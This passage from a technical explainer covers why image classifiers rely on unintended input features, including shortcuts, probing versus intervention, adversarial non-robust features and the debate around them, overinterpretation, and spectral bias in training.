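# Why neural networks misread data: mathematical accounts of what input features models respond to

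## What is an input feature, and when does a network use one?

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn one list of numbers into another. Many networks are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes, such as kinds of animal. An input feature is any measurable property of an input, from the brightness of one pixel to the presence of fur. A classifier can be right nearly every time and still depend on features that a person would ignore, such as the ground behind the animal. Researchers study which features networks detect, which ones determine the answer, and why that answer sometimes differs from the one a person would give.

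*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned very little about pneumonia. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on one hospital's scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone.

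### How a classifier turns an image into an answer

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high enters a network as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which become the input to the next layer. An example network in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) has three input values, two neurons in the middle and two at the end, and the end neuron with the higher value gives the class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studies an image network with eight layers of weights and 1,000 classes, which arrives at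 an answer in the same way.

The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the logit for "cow" is 2.0 and the logit for "camel" is 0.5, the probability of "cow" is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 82%. That probability can rise because the cow logit went up or because the camel logit went down. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to generate an image typical of one class, and they worked with logits because a search for the highest probability could have succeeded by lowering the logits of all the other classes.

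Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it, an algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The usual method is gradient descent, in which the algorithm calculates how fast the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends on the outputs and the labels, and no term in it favours features of the animal over features of the ground it stands on.

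The input gradient is the list of rates at which an output, usually a logit, changes as each input value changes, with the weights held fixed. For the score 3x₁ − x₂ + 2, the input gradient is (3, −1) at every input. In a deep network, it varies from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes to the given image.

### Three meanings of "feature"

In ordinary statistics, a feature is often one raw input value, such as a column in a table or the brightness of one pixel. A single pixel is almost useless for classifying animals, so people who study image networks usually use the word for something larger.

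Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. Examples include a measure of how furry an image is and the brightness of a single pixel. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, they rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. They call a feature useful if its value times the label is positive on average, which means that it is positively correlated with the label.

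The third meaning belongs to people who study the inside of networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a whole layer:

a(x) = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + fₙ(x)·vₙ

Here a(x) is the list of activations for input x, fᵢ(x) is the strength with which pattern i is present in x, and vᵢ is the direction that encodes it. The patterns combine by simple addition, but each one can be a very complicated function of the pixels. There can also be more patterns than neurons, in which case the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

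It is hard to say which directions count as features. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would include "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features. They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that nobody understands yet, which a network that predicts protein shapes might find. Their working definition was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and they thought it unwise to settle on a definition too early. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that some directions describe the output the network is about to give, or a step in its hidden computation, so searching the input data is the wrong way to find their meaning.

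The simplest usage is to call a function of the input an "input feature" and a feature in the network's activations a "direction". An input feature that carries information about the label is a cue. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change is a shortcut.

### Present, predictive, decodable, used

Four claims about a feature sound alike but need different evidence. For example, an imaginary dataset contains 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. The ground is grass in 450 of the cow photographs and 50 of the camel photographs, and sand in the rest.

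Grass is *present* in the data. Anyone can check this by looking at the photographs, and no network comes into it.

Grass is *predictive* because the rule "grass means cow" gives the right label for 900 of the 1,000 photographs, so its predictivity is 90%. On the scale that Ilyas and colleagues use, with +1 for grass and −1 for sand, its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These too are facts about the photographs, and they hold only for similar photographs, so researchers test networks in places absent from the training data. The dataset in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) comes from twenty fixed wildlife cameras. Each camera's background hardly changes, so testing at a different camera amounts to testing in a new place.

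Grass may be *decodable* from a layer's activations, meaning that a second, small classifier, called a probe, can use them to tell grass from sand. To test this, an experimenter runs the photographs through the trained network, records the layer's activations, and trains the probe on them. If the probe is right for 97% of new photographs, the activations contain information about the ground, but later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with its target. For example, a probe for parts of speech can succeed by detecting how common each word is.

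A network *uses* the grass in a photo of a cow if its output changes when the grass changes. To test this, an experimenter replaces the grass with sand, leaves the cow unchanged, and compares the logits for the two images.

Two toy networks show why the last claim needs a separate test. Let s measure how cow-like the animal's outline is, from −1 to +1, and let g be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Network A computes the cow logit minus the camel logit as 4s, and network B computes it as 3s + g. A positive result means "cow". If every outline is clear, so that s is either +1 or −1, both networks label all 1,000 photographs correctly, and both give 4 for a cow on grass. If the grass is replaced with sand, A still gives 4, while B drops to 2. B still labels the animal a cow, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the two networks. For a cow in fog on sand, with s = 0.2, A gives 0.8 and labels it a cow,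 while B gives −0.4 and labels it a camel.

Real networks also use features that predict the label but aren't the ones that matter. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the pictures by any of three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. People use shape, but the network used position, and when the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. Testing it on new pictures with the old layout would not have revealed this. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) extends the point to CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and captions. CLIP may correctly label a water ouzel because of the water around the bird, and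 it may mislabel a jaguar as a cheetah because the two spotted cats look alike, with the background playing no part.

A network may ignore information that a probe can decode, or use information that the probe mostly misses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid until it made no mistakes. This type of network cuts an image into patches and carries a separate list of activations, a token, for each patch. At each layer, they tested whether a probe could recover the total count from an object's token, and whether the network's answer changed when they replaced that token with one from a run on a different image. In the final layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time, yet replacing the token didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly,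 yet copying a token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. They checked 20 pairs of images in a single network with a very artificial task, so the result shows that both mismatches can occur, but not how often they do in general.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes similar evidence from work on language. In earlier experiments, known as amnesic probing, researchers deleted the information that a probe had found and watched how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's score poorly predicted the size of that change. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that neuroscientists can decode an object's category from broad stretches of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.

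An intervention is better evidence than a probe, but its results can still be hard to interpret. When experimenters disable one part of a network, later parts can partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect also reflects how the rest of the network responds. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches. Silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Changing the input has a similar weakness, because it can alter more than the intended feature. Replacing grass with sand changes the brightness as well as the color, and pasting in a new background can leave an odd edge around the cow.

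Experimenters also choose what kind of change to make. They can put two cues in conflict, for example by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin, and see which one the network follows, or they can weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue for weakening, because when cues conflict the network may follow the more conspicuous one even if it is no more predictive than the other.

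Broad training did not remove the problem in the 15 picture-question models that Yang, Lee and colleagues tested in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025). They asked the models about generated images that each contained a misleading cue, such as an open umbrella in a sunny scene. The models got between 23% and 51% of these questions right, compared with 64% to 85% of ordinary ones. These scores overstate how often such cues do harm, because the researchers started from mistakes by GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, and kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points. The models are also old now, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats familiar backgrounds as an important reason such models report objects that are not in the picture.

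### What stands out to people and what moves the model

A property is human-salient if it stands out to a person looking at the input. It is model-salient if changing it changes the model's output. In the photograph of a cow, the animal is human-salient, and the grass is also model-salient for network B.

The mismatch is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were using the smell of the paint on the walls, and when the experimenters controlled for it, the rats could no longer distinguish the colours.

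A saliency map is meant to show model-salience. It overlays the input with scores for how much each pixel contributed to one output. Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the size of the input gradient there, and remarked that one could expect the high-scoring pixels to fall on the object. That expectation is wrong for a network that relies on the background. The name adds to the confusion because vision researchers also use it for a picture of where people's eyes go first.

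The two kinds of salience differ most in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference, although the model's answer changes. The standard countermeasure is adversarial training, which produces a robust model. For each training input, the algorithm searches for the small alteration that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

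### Why "misread" is a loaded word

Saying that a network misreads an image suggests that a correct reading was available and the network missed it. That is sometimes fair, as in overfitting, where a network learns patterns that occur by chance in its training images and do not recur even in new images from the same source.

Shortcuts, by contrast, rely on real correlations in the data. Grass appears with cows in 90% of the invented photographs, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. Ilyas and colleagues note that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other cue that predicts equally well. The network that sorted stars from moons could not have learned from its training pictures that people intended it to use shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

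Whether a network has misread data therefore depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A doctor wants to know about the patient's lungs, so by that standard the pneumonia network failed, even if its statistics were sound. But the human reading is not always the right standard, because people may want a medical network to do better than they do. A cue that no radiologist has noticed could be a hospital's metal token or an early sign of disease, and we can't tell which from the fact that people missed it.

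## Do networks learn real patterns that people cannot see?

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary image datasets contain faint patterns that people do not see but that predict the label, in new images as well as in the training images. In their account, a network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an adversarial change flips the answer by altering them. For years before that, many researchers had treated adversarial examples as defects of the network, caused by the large number of input values or by chance patterns in a limited training set. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, fixing flaws in networks will not get rid of adversarial examples unless it also stops networks from using these faint patterns.

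### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f ρ-useful if its usefulness, the average of its value times the label, is at least ρ:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

Here x is an input, y is its label, and E is the average over the data. Now suppose that an adversary may add a change δ to each input, chosen from a permitted set Δ(x), such as all changes below a certain size. The feature is γ-robustly useful if

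E[ min y · f(x + δ) over all δ in Δ(x) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

The feature must still correlate with the label on average after the adversary makes the most damaging permitted change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails this one for every γ ≥ 0. For example, if furriness has a usefulness of 0.8 and the permitted changes can shift it by at most 0.1, its robust usefulness is at least 0.7. If a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.5 but the adversary can always shift it by 2, its robust usefulness is −1.5, so the adversary can make it point to the wrong class on average.

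Human perception matters here only in choosing which changes to an image are allowed. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour images, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes with a total length of up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, that is about 0.009 each, or a little over two of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. Still, people can sometimes see what misleads a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that machines gave to adversarial images, with accuracy well above chance for most of the images.

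Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every dataset has such features. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such artificial combinations. The case for non-robust features therefore rests on the experiments.

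### Images rebuilt to keep only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tested whether changing only the training images could make a network robust. They began with an adversarially trained network and treated the activations just before its logits as its features. For each training image, say a dog, they took a second training image at random, say a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels with 1,000 steps of gradient descent so that the network's activations nearly matched those for the dog, and labelled the result "dog". Any feature that the robust network did not use still came from the truck, so on average it had no connection with the label.

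They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they used the same method to build a second dataset from a standard network's activations, and those images still looked like the truck. The table gives each network's accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
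| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robust" images thus gave a fairly robust network, though it fell well short of adversarial training.

This part of the work has held up worst. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested such networks with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy in one setting fell to about 12% when every pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found 42.2% accuracy with changes of up to 3/255 and 2.0% with changes of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy at 8/255.

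Li and colleagues concluded from the gap that robust features are not enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues blame the dataset, because the network trained on it had gone back to using non-robust features. When they rebuilt images from that network's activations, the results looked like the non-robust ones. They explain that a robust feature can be made up of many non-robust ones, so a network can learn those non-robust features without learning the robust feature they form. The gain in robustness against small changes still stands, but the idea that a dataset can be purged of non-robust features has not held up.

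### Images that look mislabelled

In the second and better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new target class for each training image. They made an adversarial change to the image, too small for people to notice, that caused a trained standard network to assign it to the target class. They then relabeled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a bird might be labeled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with their correct labels.

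In one version they chose the target at random, so the visible content had almost no connection with the new label. In the other they shifted every label to the next class, so birds became "cats" and deer became "dogs". The second version is a harder test because visible features now predict the training labels well, but a network that relies on them will call birds cats on the test set and get nearly everything wrong.

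On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the network trained on random targets got 63.3% of the normal test images right, and the one trained on shifted labels got 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reduced to nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Nothing a person could see in the training images would have taught these networks the right labels, so they must have learned mainly from the small changes.

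Two checks support this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the shifted-label network by the shifted labels, its accuracy was only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. When they used a robust network to make the changes, a network trained on the changed images scored 5.8% by the correct labels and 65.5% by the shifted ones. Those changes evidently did not contain the hidden patterns.

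The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If both networks have learned the same hidden patterns, a change to those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the shifted-label images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those images.

### Two bell curves

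The paper also works through a simple case in which every step has a formula. The label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the input x comes from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, with mean y·μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The best rule for predicting y is to take the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the input values vary independently, this means multiplying each one by its entry in μ, dividing by its variance, and taking the sign of the sum.

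An invented example has two input values, x₁ and x₂. In class +1, x₁ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while x₂ has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Class −1 has the opposite means. Each value alone gives the right label about 97.7% of the time, because each mean lies two standard deviations from zero. The best rule uses the score 2x₁ + 20x₂, which is 8 for a typical member of class +1. Lowering x₁ by 0.4 reduces the score to 7.2, but lowering x₂ by 0.4 reduces it to 0. The value x₂ is as predictive as x₁ and is non-robust only because its scale is much smaller than the changes the adversary can make.

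Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training in this setting still finds the correct means but overestimates the variances. Where the true variance is s, the learned one is

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

and λ gets smaller as the adversary's allowance grows. With λ = 10, the variances in the example become about 1.19 and 0.137, and the score becomes roughly 1.7x₁ + 1.5x₂. The smallest change that flips a typical input grows from 0.40 to 1.64, while accuracy falls from 99.8% to 98.5%. The network has become safer by giving up good evidence. Its input gradient also turns towards the line that joins the two class means, from 79 degrees away to 35, which may be why the gradients of robust networks make more sense to people.

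Results from such a simple setting may not carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that on Gaussian data a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong adversary has left almost all of its training data mislabelled. The same does not happen on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give a similar example in which a network can be perfectly robust and perfectly accurate, so robustness and accuracy do not always trade off.

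### What did the new network learn from?

Several critics accepted the accuracies but doubted the explanation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an adversarial change also nudges visible features slightly towards the new label. With random targets, those features start with no connection to the label, so a network can learn from even a faint nudge. Goh trained a simple classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on normal images after training on the random-target data, so visible features may explain a good part of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted-label data it scored only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that it had designed the shifted labels partly to rule out this leakage. The lower figure of 43.7%, from the shifted-label data, is therefore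 the better evidence.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images got 49.7% of the normal test images right. Wallace also used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concludes that the labels carry information about the first network, and that the relabelled-dataset experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

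The original team replied that this closely matches its own claim. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, a second network can learn from that mistake that green goes with frogs, which will help it recognize real frogs. Imitation explains how the information reached the second network, but for the information to help with normal images, the first network must have found something that predicts the label. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also accept the result, but suggest that the changes carry interfering mixtures of useful features.

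### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Nakkiran's main objection was that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature at all. An ordinary attack adjusts an image until one network gives the target class. Nakkiran added a second condition, that ten other networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, should go on giving the true class. The attack therefore minimises

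L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are the ten others. The attack still fooled its target about 99% of the time, but it fooled a newly trained network in under 2% of cases. Ordinary attacks of the same size carried over in 52% or 82% of cases, depending on how Nakkiran measured size.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these images. The new network got less than 3% of normal test images right, compared with 24% to 33% when the experiment used ordinary attacks. It scored more than 70% when graded against the shifted labels, so it had learned to apply those labels, for example by calling birds cats.

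In a second demonstration, Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule can tell the two kinds apart even if every pixel value moves by 0.9. A network trained on these images was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had trained until it fitted almost all of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, it changed its answer on nearly every test image when the pixels moved by 0.01. The images had no hidden pattern to find, so the network became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

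Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also welcomed the finding that a new network learns nothing from changes that fail to fool other networks, because it links fooling other networks to teaching a new one. One of Nakkiran's results fits their account less well, because it shows that the preference for hidden patterns over visible ones depends on the attack. With ordinary attacks that limited the change to each pixel separately, the new network scored 23.7% by the correct labels and 40.4% by the shifted ones.

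Later work has found both kinds of adversarial change, those that use useful features and those that exploit a quirk of one network. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the original result, with 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for shifted labels, and also Nakkiran's, with 11.3% and 7.8%. To estimate how common each kind is, they trained four more copies of a network from different starting weights and measured how far an adversarial change moved the copies' average output. A score of 1 meant that the change moved it as far as replacing the image with a real one of the target class would, and a score near 0 meant that the change exploited a quirk. About 40% of successful attacks of up to 3/255 scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Quirks thus account for many of the smallest successful changes, and useful features for nearly all of the larger ones. The method assumes that copies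 of a network learn the same useful features, so it would count a useful pattern as a quirk if only one copy had learned it.

### Do the patterns help with anything else?

Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help under different training objectives, not only when a network learns to predict labels. They tried three objectives that need no labels: giving similar activations to altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks on rebuilt robust and non-robust images, then tested how accurately a probe could predict the class from the networks' activations. Each score is the probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same objective reached with the original images.

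On CIFAR-10, the robust images scored at least 0.791 under every objective, while the non-robust ones scored as low as 0.307. On a harder set of small photographs, the lowest scores were 0.672 for robust images and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different types of network trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

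Their test may be partly biased against such features. In the non-robust images, the visible content is unrelated to the label, and training without labels favours whatever fills most of the picture. A faint pattern can predict the class very well but help little in filling in a missing patch. Still, the results undercut any suggestion that non-robust features are as generally informative as the visible ones. They also suggest that the explanation of why attacks transfer applies only to networks with similar training.

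The narrower claim, that such patterns predict labels, has held up outside ordinary photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks scored well above chance on all five, including 59% at distinguishing nine kinds of tissue and 82% at distinguishing pneumonia from healthy lungs. On the tissue images, a standard network scored 89% and an adversarially trained one 76%. But when the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the standard network dropped to 25% and the adversarially trained one to 46%. The adversarially trained network did better on such altered images in four of the five sets. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so results on hospital scans could differ.

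### Enough pixels for the network, too few for a person

Hidden patterns need not involve any adversarial change. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an unaltered image on which a network would still give a confident answer. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels S for which

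f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the network's probability for class c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, and τ is a threshold such as 99%. To find S, they mask each remaining pixel in turn, remove the one whose masking lowers the probability least, and repeat. The pixels that last longest make up S. This takes too long for large photographs, so for those they use the gradient to choose many pixels to remove at once.

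Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network classifies an image with high confidence from pixels that mean nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, a network could reach 99% confidence from under 5% of an image on average, or about 50 pixels. On ImageNet, a network needed 9% of the pixels on average for 90% confidence, and many of them lay along the borders. For a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

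The researchers then kept the top 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image. One type of network classified 95.2% of whole images correctly and, without further training, 94.8% of these fragments. New networks trained only on fragments got 95.0% on fragments of test images. Four people who tried 100 of the fragments averaged 19.2%, compared with about 94% for people who see whole images. A network made robust by adversarial training also gave confident answers on meaningless fragments.

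Carter and colleagues infer that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. The 95.0% accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a trained network that had seen the whole test image chose which pixels to keep. Its choice can reveal its answer, much as Wallace's wrong labels did. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. New networks trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels got 51%, five times the rate for guessing, so a small share of the pixels carries a good deal of information, but far less than one would infer from the 95.0%.

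The fragments also differ from network to network. A second network of the same type correctly classified only 26% of the fragments selected using the first. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem", but this result shows that the training run matters too. A set of pixels can also be enough for a network to classify an image without being what the network relies on when it is given the whole image.

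More recent evidence also points to the edges of images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and a robust network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of them, as one would expect if hidden patterns help. But the robust network was right and the standard one wrong on 4.3%, and Zhang and colleagues argue that hidden patterns had misled the standard network on these images. Removing fine detail corrected 32% of the standard network's mistakes in this group, and after trimming 2% from the edges, about a third of the images were no longer in the group. Some of that recovery is probably chance, since the researchers had selected images that the standard network got wrong, and almost any change will correct a few of them. Trimming also created about as many new mistakes of the same kind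 in other photographs, so it did not make the network more reliable overall.

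## Which patterns does training pick up first?

Nakkiran's network for black and white images became fragile only late in training, so what a network responds to can depend on how long it has trained. There are several mathematical accounts of the order in which a network learns patterns. In all of them, networks tend to learn simple patterns first, but "simple" can mean that a pattern changes gradually as the input changes, that it correlates strongly with the label, or that it involves only a few input values at a time.

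### Learning speeds in a nearly linear network

When a layer has very many neurons, small changes to each weight are enough to change the output a lot. The output then stays close to a linear function of the weights throughout training, although it is still a non-linear function of the input. Researchers call this lazy training, and it lets them calculate how fast a network learns.

The calculation uses a kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how strongly training on one input affects another. To compute it, take the rate at which each weight changes the output at x, multiply it by the rate at which the same weight changes the output at x′, and add up the products. For n training inputs, these values fill an n-by-n table H. If the loss is the squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the list of errors e to

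e(t + 1) = e(t) − η·H·e(t)

where the learning rate η scales the size of the step. Some patterns of error, the eigenvectors of H, shrink under this rule without changing shape. Their counterparts over all possible inputs are the kernel's eigenfunctions. Any target splits into a sum of such components, and after t steps the share of component i's error that remains is

(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ηλᵢt)

where λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue. With η = 0.1, a component with λ = 1 falls to 1% of its starting error in about 46 steps, and one with λ = 0.01 takes about 4,600. If training stops after 500 steps, the first error has practically gone, while 61% of the second remains.

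Two similar photographs show why smooth patterns usually have large eigenvalues. Suppose K is 1 between each photograph and itself and 0.9 between the two. If both outputs need to rise by the same amount, each correction helps the other, and the eigenvalue is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If one needs to rise and the other to fall by the same amount, the corrections mostly cancel, and the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common 19 times faster than how they differ. Across a whole dataset, corrections add up when the target varies slowly, because neighbouring inputs have similar errors, and cancel when the target flips back and forth between neighbours.

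Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for a two-layer network whose inputs lie evenly around a circle. The eigenfunctions are then sine and cosine waves, and a wave with an even frequency k has the eigenvalue

2(k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²)

For large k, the eigenvalue is close to 2/(π²k²), so doubling the frequency makes learning take about four times as long. Odd frequencies from 3 upwards have an eigenvalue of zero unless each neuron adds an adjustable constant, called a bias, to its total. Without biases, a network matched 51 training points from the wave cos 3θ but was badly wrong between them. Whether a pattern is simple for a network to learn therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the pattern.

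Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that a two-layer network with enough neurons and training examples learns the components with the largest eigenvalues at the rate their eigenvalues imply, even if it is too narrow to learn the rest. They also studied inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where the components are polynomials of increasing degree. With a thousand dimensions, each extra degree can multiply the training time by about a thousand.

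### Experiments with waves and noisy labels

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named this tendency spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest.

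They then trained the network to tell apart two classes of handwritten digit, with a wave added to the labels as noise. Slow waves lowered the network's best score against the true labels, but fast waves hardly affected it, because the network fitted the true labels before it fitted the fast waves. Random labelling errors are also a high-frequency pattern, since they give similar images different labels. Basri and colleagues randomly changed half the labels in a set of digits, and accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the errors. This is consistent with Nakkiran's network becoming fragile late in training.

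Basri and colleagues also tested their prediction that learning time grows as k² by measuring how long networks took to reduce the error for a single wave of frequency k to 5%. The time grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, close to the prediction, both in two-layer networks and in networks with five and ten hidden layers. The inputs in these tests lay on a circle. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when inputs lie on a more intricate curved surface, so the ranking of frequencies found on a circle may not hold for photographs.

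For photographs, "frequency" can describe either the image or the function the network learns. Fine texture is a high frequency within the image, whereas spectral bias concerns how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. A network can therefore respond to fine texture through a very smooth function. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples of each class.

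### What a fixed kernel leaves out

In lazy training, the kernel comes from the random starting weights, so the ranking of patterns is fixed before training uses any labels. Real networks change their features as they train, which the spectral account cannot describe. For example, a neuron that starts with random weights may come to detect edges, making patterns made of edges easier to learn.

The theorems about lazy training also assume enormous networks. In the one that Basri and colleagues build on, the required number of neurons grows with the seventh power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples that is 10²¹, and other factors raise it further. Their experiments followed the predictions with only 4,000 neurons, so the condition is much stricter than it needs to be. But Basri and colleagues left open whether lazy training explains much about large practical systems.

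Evidence suggests that changing features during training matters. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) describes a task in which only the joint behaviour of four or more input values distinguishes the two classes. Ordinary networks needed far fewer examples to learn it than models that kept their features at random starting values and trained only the final weights.

### One feature at a time

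*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Let r(x) be the part of the target that the active neurons have not yet fitted. A dormant neuron's utility, U, is the average over the data of r(x) times the neuron's output, with its weights rescaled to a total length of 1.

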